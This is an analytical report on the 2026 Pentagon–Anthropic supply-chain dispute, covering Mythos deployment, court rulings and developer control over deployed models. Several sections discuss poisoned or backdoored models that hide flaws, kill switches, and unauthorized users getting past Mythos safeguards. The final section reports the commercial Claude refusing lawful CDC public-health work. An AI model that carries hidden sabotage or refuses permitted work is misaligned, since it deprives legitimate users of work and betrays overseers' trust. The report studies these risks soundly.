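But the argument supports adding suppliers, not removing Anthropic. If the Pentagon had wanted only a backup, it could have kept Claude and added OpenAI, xAI and Google. Michael's reason for excluding Anthropic was still its claim to a say over military uses.

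Michael's 12 May proposal to run Mythos alongside OpenAI's security models fits his preference for having several suppliers. But OpenAI's rival model was then only five days old, and an office that had come to depend on Mythos in April would have repeated the mistake he regretted, again with Anthropic.

### "A national security moment"

On CNBC, Michael treated Mythos as separate from Anthropic's status as a supply-chain risk. According to CNA's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps*, he called the model "a national security moment" on 12 May and linked it to hardening networks, which means removing weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

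He was describing how every network has become more exposed to attack. A flaw can sit unnoticed in a program for 20 years and do little harm if finding it takes a rare expert many weeks. Once a model can find it in hours, whoever runs the program has to assume that an attacker will find it too. This is true whether or not the Pentagon does business with Anthropic, because attackers might steal Mythos or get a similar model from someone else. If the Pentagon refused to use Mythos, the flaws would remain and its defenders would find them more slowly.

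Good evidence for the urgency comes from outside Anthropic. Mozilla engineers reported on 7 May that they had used Mythos to find 271 security flaws in their Firefox browser over two months, according to Threat Beat's summary of an Ars Technica article. They partly credited software they had built to guide the model through Firefox's code. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Milken Institute (2026) audience in May that the government's systems had the kinds of flaws that Mythos finds. He saw a chance to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world".

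The government needs to find the flaws in its networks before an enemy does, even if every accusation in Michael's memorandum is true. This part of the Pentagon's case therefore does not depend on the disputed events of the winter.

### Using the tool without trusting its maker

Michael's case also depended on the risk varying with the use, because urgency alone does not make a suspect company's product safe to use. He had made this distinction in March. Semafor reported that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons for him with a model that carried Anthropic's "policy bias", but if Boeing wanted to build commercial jets with it, "have at it". In April Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said that the military needed full access to Anthropic's models if the technology was integrated into sensitive systems (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’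 in Iran conflict* (2026)).

An untrusted model is better used to search for vulnerabilities than to choose targets. Neither of the two usage restrictions applies to patching software, so Anthropic and the Pentagon had no dispute over this use. If Mythos refused a request or missed a flaw, the network would be no weaker than before, while a refusal during a strike could get people killed. Engineers can also check the model's work before acting on it, but someone using a model during a battle may not have time to.

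Michael also made a useful comparison with Chinese models. According to Jain, he told CNBC that the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating those too. That doesn't mean the Pentagon trusts Chinese AI companies. But an agency can study a Chinese model on an isolated machine that holds no secrets. The comparison is weaker for a model that staff run on classified systems, and weaker still if they install the patches it writes. Michael feared that Anthropic might poison a model, and a poisoned model could do damage by writing faulty patches.

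His argument therefore depends on precautions that the Pentagon has not described. It would be strong if the NSA kept Mythos away from working systems, gave it only the code it needed and had people check every patch. Without those precautions, the Pentagon was revealing its own weaknesses in unusual detail to a supplier it called dangerous.

The argument also depends on the work being defensive and temporary. The patching was defensive, but the NSA was also using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, and the need to harden American networks cannot justify that. Michael gave no date for ending the work. If the rival models he expected were late, the Pentagon would have to choose between keeping Anthropic's model and searching its networks with a weaker one.

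## The case that using Mythos contradicts the ban

In April Axios reported that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. Michael announced the Mythos deployment on 12 May, after the government filed its brief defending the FASCSA designation on 6 May and before the D.C. Circuit heard argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin in California and a group of former national security officials have all since cited Mythos against the ban, though for different purposes.

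### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the documents Hegseth signed on 3 March. In his Section 3252 letter, he told Anthropic that its products created a supply-chain risk in the Pentagon's "covered systems", that excluding them was necessary to protect national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Under Section 3252, covered systems are national security systems, including those used for intelligence work, for commanding forces and in weapons. The FASCSA determination made much the same findings and added that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

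The next step in the argument is that officials who believed a supplier might sabotage its product would not let that product search their systems for weaknesses. A model has to read code that would be valuable to an enemy in order to find vulnerabilities. A sabotaged model could also leave certain flaws out of its report, so that staff would think their network was safer than it was.

But Michael acknowledged that officials let an Anthropic model do this work. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on classified systems, the kind the designations were meant to protect, and the NSA was still using it in August.

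Critics draw two separate conclusions. The first is that officials did not really fear Anthropic and used the claimed fear as a pretext. The second is that the ban was broader than the risk required, which could be true even if every official was sincere. Some defenses of the officials' sincerity also make the ban harder to justify.

### Whether officials meant what they said

Urgency is a reasonable answer to the charge of insincerity, because an official can distrust a company and still use its product if going without it is more dangerous. Michael thought attackers would soon have tools like Mythos. But this answer holds only if he considered sabotage unlikely or expected his staff to catch it, because a model that hides flaws doesn't help someone who urgently needs to find them. The answer is therefore more plausible if Michael was wary of Anthropic than if he believed the company was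 a "hostile party", as his memorandum put it.

Michael's distinction between finding bugs and fighting battles is a better answer, but it addresses only one of the Pentagon's two fears, that Claude would refuse a task. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this concern, writing that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. An official with that worry could comfortably use Mythos to check software. But the Pentagon also feared that the model could be secretly corrupted, which would be dangerous in security work too.

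The Pentagon's use of Mythos is therefore evidence that it did not fear sabotage, but only weak evidence about whether it feared refusals. This made the argument more useful in the California case, which concerned Section 3252, than in the Washington case, which concerned FASCSA. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas FASCSA covers "any person". The D.C. Circuit also held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, so the Pentagon could rely on it without believing that Anthropic was hostile.

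Anthropic made an earlier version of this argument in an emergency motion on 11 March, almost four weeks before it announced Mythos. It pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to supply Claude for up to six more months while forbidding contractors to use it. That had an innocent explanation, because the military was using Claude in a war and removing it overnight could have put troops at risk. The same explanation does not work for Mythos, which the Pentagon had only just received.

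Mythos was also the kind of product the government's lawyers said they were worried about. By the summer, their case rested on the risk that Anthropic could tamper with a product before delivering it. Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon had effectively abandoned its original justification, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US Defense Department's evolving justifications doom AI blacklisting* (2026). At a hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 30 July, James Harlow of the Justice Department said each update gave Anthropic a new opportunity to slip in a guardrail, according to Parloff's live notes (2026).

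The Claude models that the Pentagon was removing had already passed its tests, and the government did not claim that its audit of them had found anything malicious. Mythos was a new model from a company that the Pentagon had labelled a danger a month earlier. If Harlow was right about the source of the danger, the Pentagon was adopting a riskier model than the ones it was removing.

Officials may also have disagreed. Axios reported in April that some defence officials still insisted that the military could not trust Anthropic to be there when needed, while others in the administration wanted the fight to end so that they could use the company's tools. Inconsistency between offices is weaker evidence of a pretext than inconsistency by one person. But this explanation is harder for the Pentagon to rely on because Michael both wrote the risk assessment and announced the deployment.

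### Whether the ban was broader than the risk

If the Pentagon found a way to run Mythos on sensitive systems at a risk it could accept, it had a milder option than exclusion, at least for that kind of work. That would support the case that the ban was too broad, regardless of what Hegseth or Michael privately believed.

Michael's distinction between uses supports his critics' case. If checking software is safe enough and choosing targets is not, the Pentagon could have barred Claude from weapons, targeting and command systems and allowed it elsewhere. Davies instead ordered it removed from every system and network. In August the Pentagon still did not allow staff to write code with Claude, a use close to the work the NSA was doing with Mythos.

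Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees without that discussion. Michael later declared that the Pentagon had considered less restrictive options, but he did not name any.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, argued that Hegseth should have considered narrower purchasing decisions and operational controls. The company accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors, so it was objecting to being designated a supply chain risk rather than to losing a customer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the finding that immediate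 designation was the only reasonable option.

One practical argument for a broad ban is that a rule that depends on how Claude is used is hard to police. An office with permission to use Claude for one harmless task may start using it for other tasks, and contractors who cannot tell which of their programs rely on Claude would struggle to follow the rule. The government also told the California court that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor, although Michael had not mentioned this in his memorandum.

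Davies' exemptions are the best reply to the argument about urgency. They allow critical work that has no alternative, so the ban is narrower than it looks. But this helps the Pentagon only if the NSA had an exemption. If the NSA used Mythos without one, the ban did not fit the Pentagon's own needs.

The removal period is less helpful to the Pentagon on this point, because Hegseth found the danger urgent enough to require immediate action yet kept Anthropic as a supplier for six months. Lin did not consider the risk from future models an emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install them. The Pentagon could have kept the versions it had tested and refused new ones. Harlow would answer that the Pentagon needs the latest models, and that a frozen version of Claude would soon have fallen behind. That is a good reason to change suppliers over time, but it does not explain why the Pentagon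 had to label Anthropic a security risk.

Taken together, the use of Mythos is better evidence that the ban was too broad than that the fear was invented.

### How Judge Lin used Mythos

Before the July hearing, Lin asked the government in writing whether any agency doing national security work had expanded its use of Claude, including Mythos. Harlow objected that the answer was sensitive and that anything agencies did after the designation was irrelevant. Lin replied that expanding the use of Anthropic's models seemed inconsistent with believing that the company would poison one. She explained that she had been a prosecutor and that what people do after a crime sometimes sheds light on their motives, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a courtroom spectator's account.

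Harlow said he was not authorised to give a substantive answer that day and asked for a week to prepare. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, agreed that the question was relevant but did not press it. According to Parloff, he said that a strong relationship with the government mattered to Anthropic and that the company's priority was a prompt final judgment. Anthropic had reason to be careful, since it was citing the government's interest in Mythos as evidence while trying to encourage that interest.

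Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In the introduction to her order, she cited the government's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later talks about Mythos. "None of that is consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur," she wrote. She later added that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

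Her evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, declared that it had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model, had given government partners access and was still in frequent contact with agencies about how to use it. He described Amodei's talks at the White House on 17 April as "productive and constructive". Anthropic also submitted news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was setting up rules to let agencies use Mythos and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

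Lin did not mention Michael's statement of 12 May. Anthropic could have relied on it, since it filed its motion in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California four weeks later, on 10 June. The statement would have been better evidence than most of what Lin cited, because Michael wrote the risk assessment and was speaking publicly about using the model. White House officials and NASA had not written the assessment, and their interest in Mythos is little evidence of what Michael or Hegseth believed. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but Lin had only press reports that it used Mythos.

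Mythos was not essential to the ruling, because Lin had already found, without relying on it, that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She then considered whether the government would win under a more lenient test that courts use when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under that test, the government's legitimate interests can outweigh a contractor's right to speak. Lin cited Mythos here to show that the government's security concern was not believable.

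She also found that the Pentagon's reasons for the designation appeared to be a pretext under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. She based this finding on the rushed timing and changing explanations, with the 4 March email as further support, and did not cite Mythos. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the documents the agency had at the time, but they may consider later events when deciding constitutional claims.

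Harlow's objection about timing has some merit. Later behaviour is good evidence of an earlier motive when little has changed in between, but Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. An official could sincerely have wanted Anthropic out on 3 March and then decided in April that the new model was worth the risk.

Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. He objected that she had discounted what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier of mission-critical AI. But if senior NSA officials were right that the Pentagon's systems would be far harder to secure without Mythos, Anthropic was again becoming such a supplier without having accepted the Pentagon's terms.

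### The Defense Production Act threat

Lin's two other examples avoid the timing problem because both date from within about a week of the designation. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Hegseth threatened to invoke the act at his meeting with Amodei on 24 February. Lin reasoned that doing so would have treated the company as "essential to national security rather than a threat to it". She also noted that Hegseth had said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering.

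It is uncertain whether Hegseth could have carried out the threat. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides.

A supplier can be both essential and dangerous. Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply software makes sense if he feared that the company, the Pentagon's only supplier on classified networks, would refuse a task. The threat makes much less sense if he feared sabotage, because forcing Anthropic to hand over more software would give it both an opportunity for sabotage and a grievance.

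If Hegseth's other threat was only a negotiating tactic, his threat of the supply-chain designation probably was too, because he made both at the same meeting to win the same concession. That would support Lin's view that the security findings came afterwards.

### Michael's email of 4 March

Michael sent Amodei the email two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. He wrote that they were "very close" and that he had gone over the latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers. He also thanked Amodei for working fast and said he hoped the new wording would work because he was "running out of time". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company as hostile.

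The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating if it had been angry about Anthropic's public statements. But Lin thought that Michael was working privately towards a contract while Hegseth and Trump made a public example of the company. She found it plausible that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal once the punishment was over.

Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk came from Anthropic's terms and its conduct in the talks, so he could reasonably have believed that a signed agreement on acceptable terms would remove much of the danger. But that belief does not fit the government's later position that the risk of tampering existed whatever the contract allowed.

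The email is stronger evidence of insincerity than the use of Mythos, because the official who wrote the risk assessment sent it the same week, about the same product. The usual defenses of using Mythos don't explain the email. Michael was negotiating a new agreement for general military use. He was not responding to a sudden wave of software flaws, seeking help only with finding bugs, or asking for a few more months to finish an old agreement.

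### The former officials' brief

On 20 October, 17 former senior national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling that upheld the FASCSA designation, MeriTalk reported. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. The group had served under presidents of both parties, although these three held those posts under Democrats. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians also urged a rehearing that day, according to Foretek (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote that it would probably take the case.

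The former officials also accused the Pentagon of using a pretext, but their evidence was the order of events. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination. In their view, an agency should first identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasons. They called "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext. They also warned that AI companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

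In a separate argument, they wrote that the United States is competing with China over AI and that the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos is an example of what the country could lose by excluding Anthropic. The officials could have been sincere even if this argument is right, since people can honestly fear a supplier and still choose a remedy that does more harm than good.

The example is weaker than it first appears, because the NSA was using Mythos despite the designation. The designation did more harm to the terms of that use, since the Pentagon would have little assurance of getting Anthropic's next model with the company ruled out as a vendor.

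## The White House and other agencies: access to Mythos despite the dispute

A third group of officials, mostly outside the Pentagon, wanted Mythos whatever they thought of Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an administration official as saying that "every agency except War wants to" use the company's models. The official cited the Department of Energy, which worries about a Chinese attack on the electric grid and has no stake in an argument about weapons.

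The two usage restrictions would rarely affect a civilian department's work, although the surveillance restriction could matter to a law enforcement agency. The Energy Department helps protect the power grid and the Treasury helps protect the financial system, and both could use Mythos to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable to attack.

Some of these officials disliked Anthropic. One accused it of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", but admitted that this was working and said the government had a duty to evaluate every leading model.

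### The talks of April 2026

In early March the White House was preparing an executive order to remove Anthropic's AI from the whole government, Axios reported. Mythos reversed that within weeks. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urged Wall Street leaders to use it to check their systems. The Treasury had said in March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, but it was soon seeking Mythos to find flaws in its software, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

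On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, sent Cabinet departments, including the Pentagon, an email headed "Mythos Model Access". He works at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets technology rules for federal agencies. Barbaccia wrote that officials were arranging safeguards with AI companies and the intelligence agencies "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He promised more information in the coming weeks but did not promise access.

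Three days later, an OMB spokesperson said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy process under way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026). Barbaccia's staff were probably working on safeguards without having adopted any rules. The denial weakens the press reports about OMB that Anthropic later gave to the California court.

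Also on 17 April, Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Both sides called the meeting productive. Sources told Axios that the next steps would concern how departments other than the Pentagon used Mythos, so the talks bypassed the military dispute.

By the end of the month, White House staff were drafting an executive action that would let agencies bypass the supply-chain-risk designation. One source described it to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in". Staff discussed possible wording with companies, including guidance that could have withdrawn OMB's earlier directive against using Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon dropped the designation, it and Anthropic would still disagree about the all-lawful-uses clause.

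Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that when the government regulates a company through a contract, the agency that negotiates it ends up making policy for everyone. Other agencies then look for exceptions, she said, because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

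Trump signed an order on 2 June that mentions neither Anthropic nor the designation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the NSA's director decide which models are skilled enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". The Department of Homeland Security must help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including these models where appropriate. Trump also told Hegseth to make defending the Pentagon's own networks a priority. A standard clause preserved the legal powers of department heads, so Hegseth's designation stood. The order gave civilian agencies a possible route to models like Mythos without requiring the White House to say whether the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic.

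### Who had the model, and Cyber Command's "no politics"

In late April, only some agencies had Mythos, Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity*, an Axios newsletter. The NSA had it, although it is part of the Pentagon, which was phasing Anthropic out. The Commerce Department's institute for testing AI models also had it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for network defence, did not, even though Anthropic had briefed its staff before the release.

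The dispute also affected staffing at the testing institute. The administration forced out the institute's new head after four days because he had worked with Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Sabin relayed.

US Cyber Command wanted to avoid depending on any one company. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Sabin that the command was building systems that let operators switch between models from different companies. He said operators might want a specialised product or even an openly available Chinese model, so the command needed to be able to change quickly, with "no politics". The command had its first dedicated AI budget in 2026 and was spending part of it on this work and on trials of commercial models.

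Novotny's plan deals well with a supplier that withdraws its product or falls behind, but less well with one that hides a fault in the model, because operators have to notice the fault before they can respond by switching models. Novotny said that Cyber Command checks that a model does what its staff intend, but he did not tell Sabin which models the command was using. Cyber Command was also still part of the Pentagon, where Davies had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from cyber warfare systems, so being able to switch to Mythos did not mean it was allowed to.

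The Pentagon's use of Mythos may have gone beyond the NSA. One person familiar with the matter told the BBC, in a story republished by MyJoyOnline, that Pentagon employees had used Claude tools, including Mythos models, "throughout the whole period of the controversy".

### Why the White House held access back

While some White House staff were looking for a way to give agencies Mythos, others were trying to keep it from more companies. On 29 April an administration official confirmed that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies and organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access. Officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own work, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. David Sacks, a White House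 adviser on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The company had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive, as The Decoder noted in *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing the additions with the government. Neither side published figures. If the officials' worry was genuine, they already believed the government needed to use Mythos heavily.

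Security was another reason to go slowly. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Each new participant gives intruders another way in. But a smaller programme leaves more software unchecked, including commercial programs that the government runs.

Gizmodo found it odd that the White House had any veto over Anthropic's list. Trump's June order offered companies a voluntary version of that arrangement. A developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing.

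Ten days later the administration used export law to compel Anthropic anyway. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had warned officials that users could get past the safeguards on two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Security experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Amodei realised that Anthropic would have to take them offline and called Lutnick that night. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

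Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026). Michael had feared that a supplier would leave the military without a tool it relied on, but in this case the government's own restrictions interrupted the work.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it undercut efforts to govern AI internationally. Federal agencies also had reason to worry, because they can't plan months of patching around a model that the Commerce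 Department might switch off.

### Capability and trust

The case for civilian access is strong because, like Michael's case for urgent patching, it doesn't depend on who was right in the February dispute. Civilian officials could also set aside the fear that Claude would refuse an order in battle, since most of them would never use it in combat.

Civilian agencies had no comparable answer on sabotage, which would harm the Treasury or the electric grid just as it would a military network. If Hegseth was right that Anthropic might corrupt its products, these agencies needed a reason to think they could detect it. Needing the model did not give them one. Neither did the model's abilities, since a fault could be harder to find in a more capable model.

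In the June dispute, the Commerce Department's testing institute and the NSA examined Anthropic's changes to the new models, rejected the first attempt and got further fixes before the release. They were looking for ways outsiders could defeat the safeguards, which is a different problem from a fault planted by the developer. Still, they made access depend on tests instead of opinions of Amodei, and officials could extend that method to other risks.

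Superior capability is also a poor reason to excuse any company from scrutiny, because competitors can catch up quickly. By 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was matching Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An agency that cared only about performance could then have bought from OpenAI, which had no quarrel with the Pentagon. By late June, Axios reported, many developers considered Anthropic ahead again and were measuring new models against its Fable 5.

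### Lutnick, Michael and Trump

Trump had softened his view of Anthropic by 19 June. When asked whether the company or Amodei was a threat to national security, he replied, "not now, but a week ago, maybe", according to CNA's *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*. He was apparently referring to the export-control dispute. The Pentagon had applied its label more than three months earlier, and his administration was still defending it in court.

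Lutnick went further in early September. "We trust Anthropic," he said when asked about Amodei. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026), which published the interview on 2 September, credited much of the improvement in relations to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had taken a larger role in dealing with the White House. Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers from the G20 countries that day, and Brown praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres.

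Michael responded on X the next day that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). He was right about the law, since the FASCSA designation remained in force.

The two men were probably judging Anthropic by its responses to different requests. Lutnick did not say what the company had done, but it had fixed its safeguards and cooperated on releases, as his department had asked. It had not signed the all-lawful-uses clause, as the Pentagon had asked it to. Lutnick's trust also seems to have come partly from better personal relations, which have no bearing on whether a model is safe to run on a classified network.

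The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September. Two days later Trump had a private dinner with Amodei. CBS News described Amodei as calling for AI safeguards that the president had rejected (*Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). AP reported that Amodei had argued that month for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up (*Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*, 2026). The BBC reported two meetings at the White House in the same week as the dinner, one of which may have been the dinner itself. After a meeting that other technology leaders also attended, Amodei told reporters that "if we work with the president, we can win safely", and Trump called him "great" and "fantastic". They were talking about the dangers of AI in general, not military contracts.

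The dispute continued despite this warmth. On 18 November the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Two days after that filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, "just because, frankly, they don't want to do the things that we need", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two usage restrictions that the California court found. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", nor for its supply chain or anything else the company refused to do, which does not rule out using it to check software.

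Michael's November explanation also strengthens the case of the officials who wanted Mythos, probably more than he intended. In March he had warned of hidden backdoors and a hostile supplier, which would endanger any agency. But if the risk is "just" that Anthropic refuses certain military work, it matters little to a department that only wants to find flaws in its own software.

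## Whether Anthropic could tamper with or withhold a model in military use

Lawyers argued in two courts over Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. A developer's control over a model that a customer already has depends mostly on whose computers run it and who decides when to replace it.

### How Anthropic delivered Claude Gov

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. After training, the developer can copy the weights onto another organisation's computers, where the model can run without the developer's involvement. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in deploying the model ended once it had provided a copy to the Pentagon or a main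 contractor. Anthropic could not change or shut down that copy afterwards.

The copy was also static, meaning that its weights did not change with use. Anthropic cannot send small updates to a copy of Claude that is already running, as many software companies do with their programs. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon chooses when to install it.

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each replacement model by giving it prompts resembling the work it would do and comparing its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

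The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitoring tool, which gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, so if an officer had broken one of the two usage restrictions, the company would probably have learned of it from a contractor or the press.

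This account comes largely from court declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon, which was running the system, could have contradicted them and did not. Its lawyers also relied on one executive's description of the tests in their arguments.

### The claims the government gave up

Michael raised the fear of interference during an operation in his memorandum of 2 March. He repeated it to the California court on 17 March, declaring it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and described only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin took this as a concession that the original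 fear was "entirely unfounded".

The government backed down more slowly in Washington. In its April brief, Anthropic was still answering a newer declaration in which Michael listed ways the company could affect a model before and after delivery. One concern was that Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give them access and that they would work under its supervision. Like any contractor's staff, engineers with access to a system could damage it, but the Pentagon can remove them, while it would have no such control over a secret backdoor.

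The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Katsas also set the claim aside at the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May. "Forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He thought the Pentagon's worry that the model is unpredictable was still valid.

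Katsas was right that a fixed model can surprise its users. Anthropic told the court that Claude, like all AI models, can behave unpredictably, and a prompt unlike any in the tests may produce an unexpected answer. But this unpredictability is a different problem from tampering, and replacing Claude with another company's equally opaque model would not solve it.

Michael's warning that Claude would "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data was weaker, because a deployed copy is not trained further. The copy may become less useful as the world changes, for example when an enemy buys equipment that appeared after the model's training, but replacing it with a newer model would fix that.

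### What Anthropic could still control

Anthropic still controls how it trains each model before delivery. According to the D.C. Circuit majority, it "encodes restrictions into Claude" that stop the model from performing certain tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judges disagreed about whether this legally counts as manipulation, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks can still refuse them on a classified network, which Anthropic cannot access.

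The majority also thought the Pentagon could not realistically protect itself by keeping an old model. It wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth's 30-day target for getting new models to the military also leaves testers little time to look for hidden changes.

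Anthropic could also withhold future models, or supply them with more restrictions. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government in May, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic could do this openly, by announcing that its next model came with a third restriction. The Pentagon would then have to accept the restriction, keep the old model or switch to another supplier.

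Anthropic had been relaxing its restrictions, and it proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. Swingle was therefore predicting that the company would change direction, which could happen, but little in its past conduct supported this.

Anthropic argued that a company planning to secretly sabotage military operations would have signed the Pentagon's contract and kept its place in the supply chain. That is persuasive against a long-standing plot, but less so against the possibility that Anthropic's leaders might object to a future war and act on it. But Lin found that the government had no concrete reason to believe that the company had tried to interfere with an operation or planned to.

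### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The refusals that government lawyers cited in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California date from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude. The court did not describe the prompts. Questions about dangerous germs could plausibly have set off Anthropic's safeguards against making biological weapons.

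Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use the model for its work. During the contract talks, Amodei told Michael by email that the issue was "now almost resolved". Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had added the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer, but it shows how a model can obstruct lawful work without anyone intending it. Anthropic had designed the commercial model for the general public, and it refused requests from the CDC, a legitimate user with unusual needs. Soldiers could have the same problem if Anthropic misjudged what they ask.

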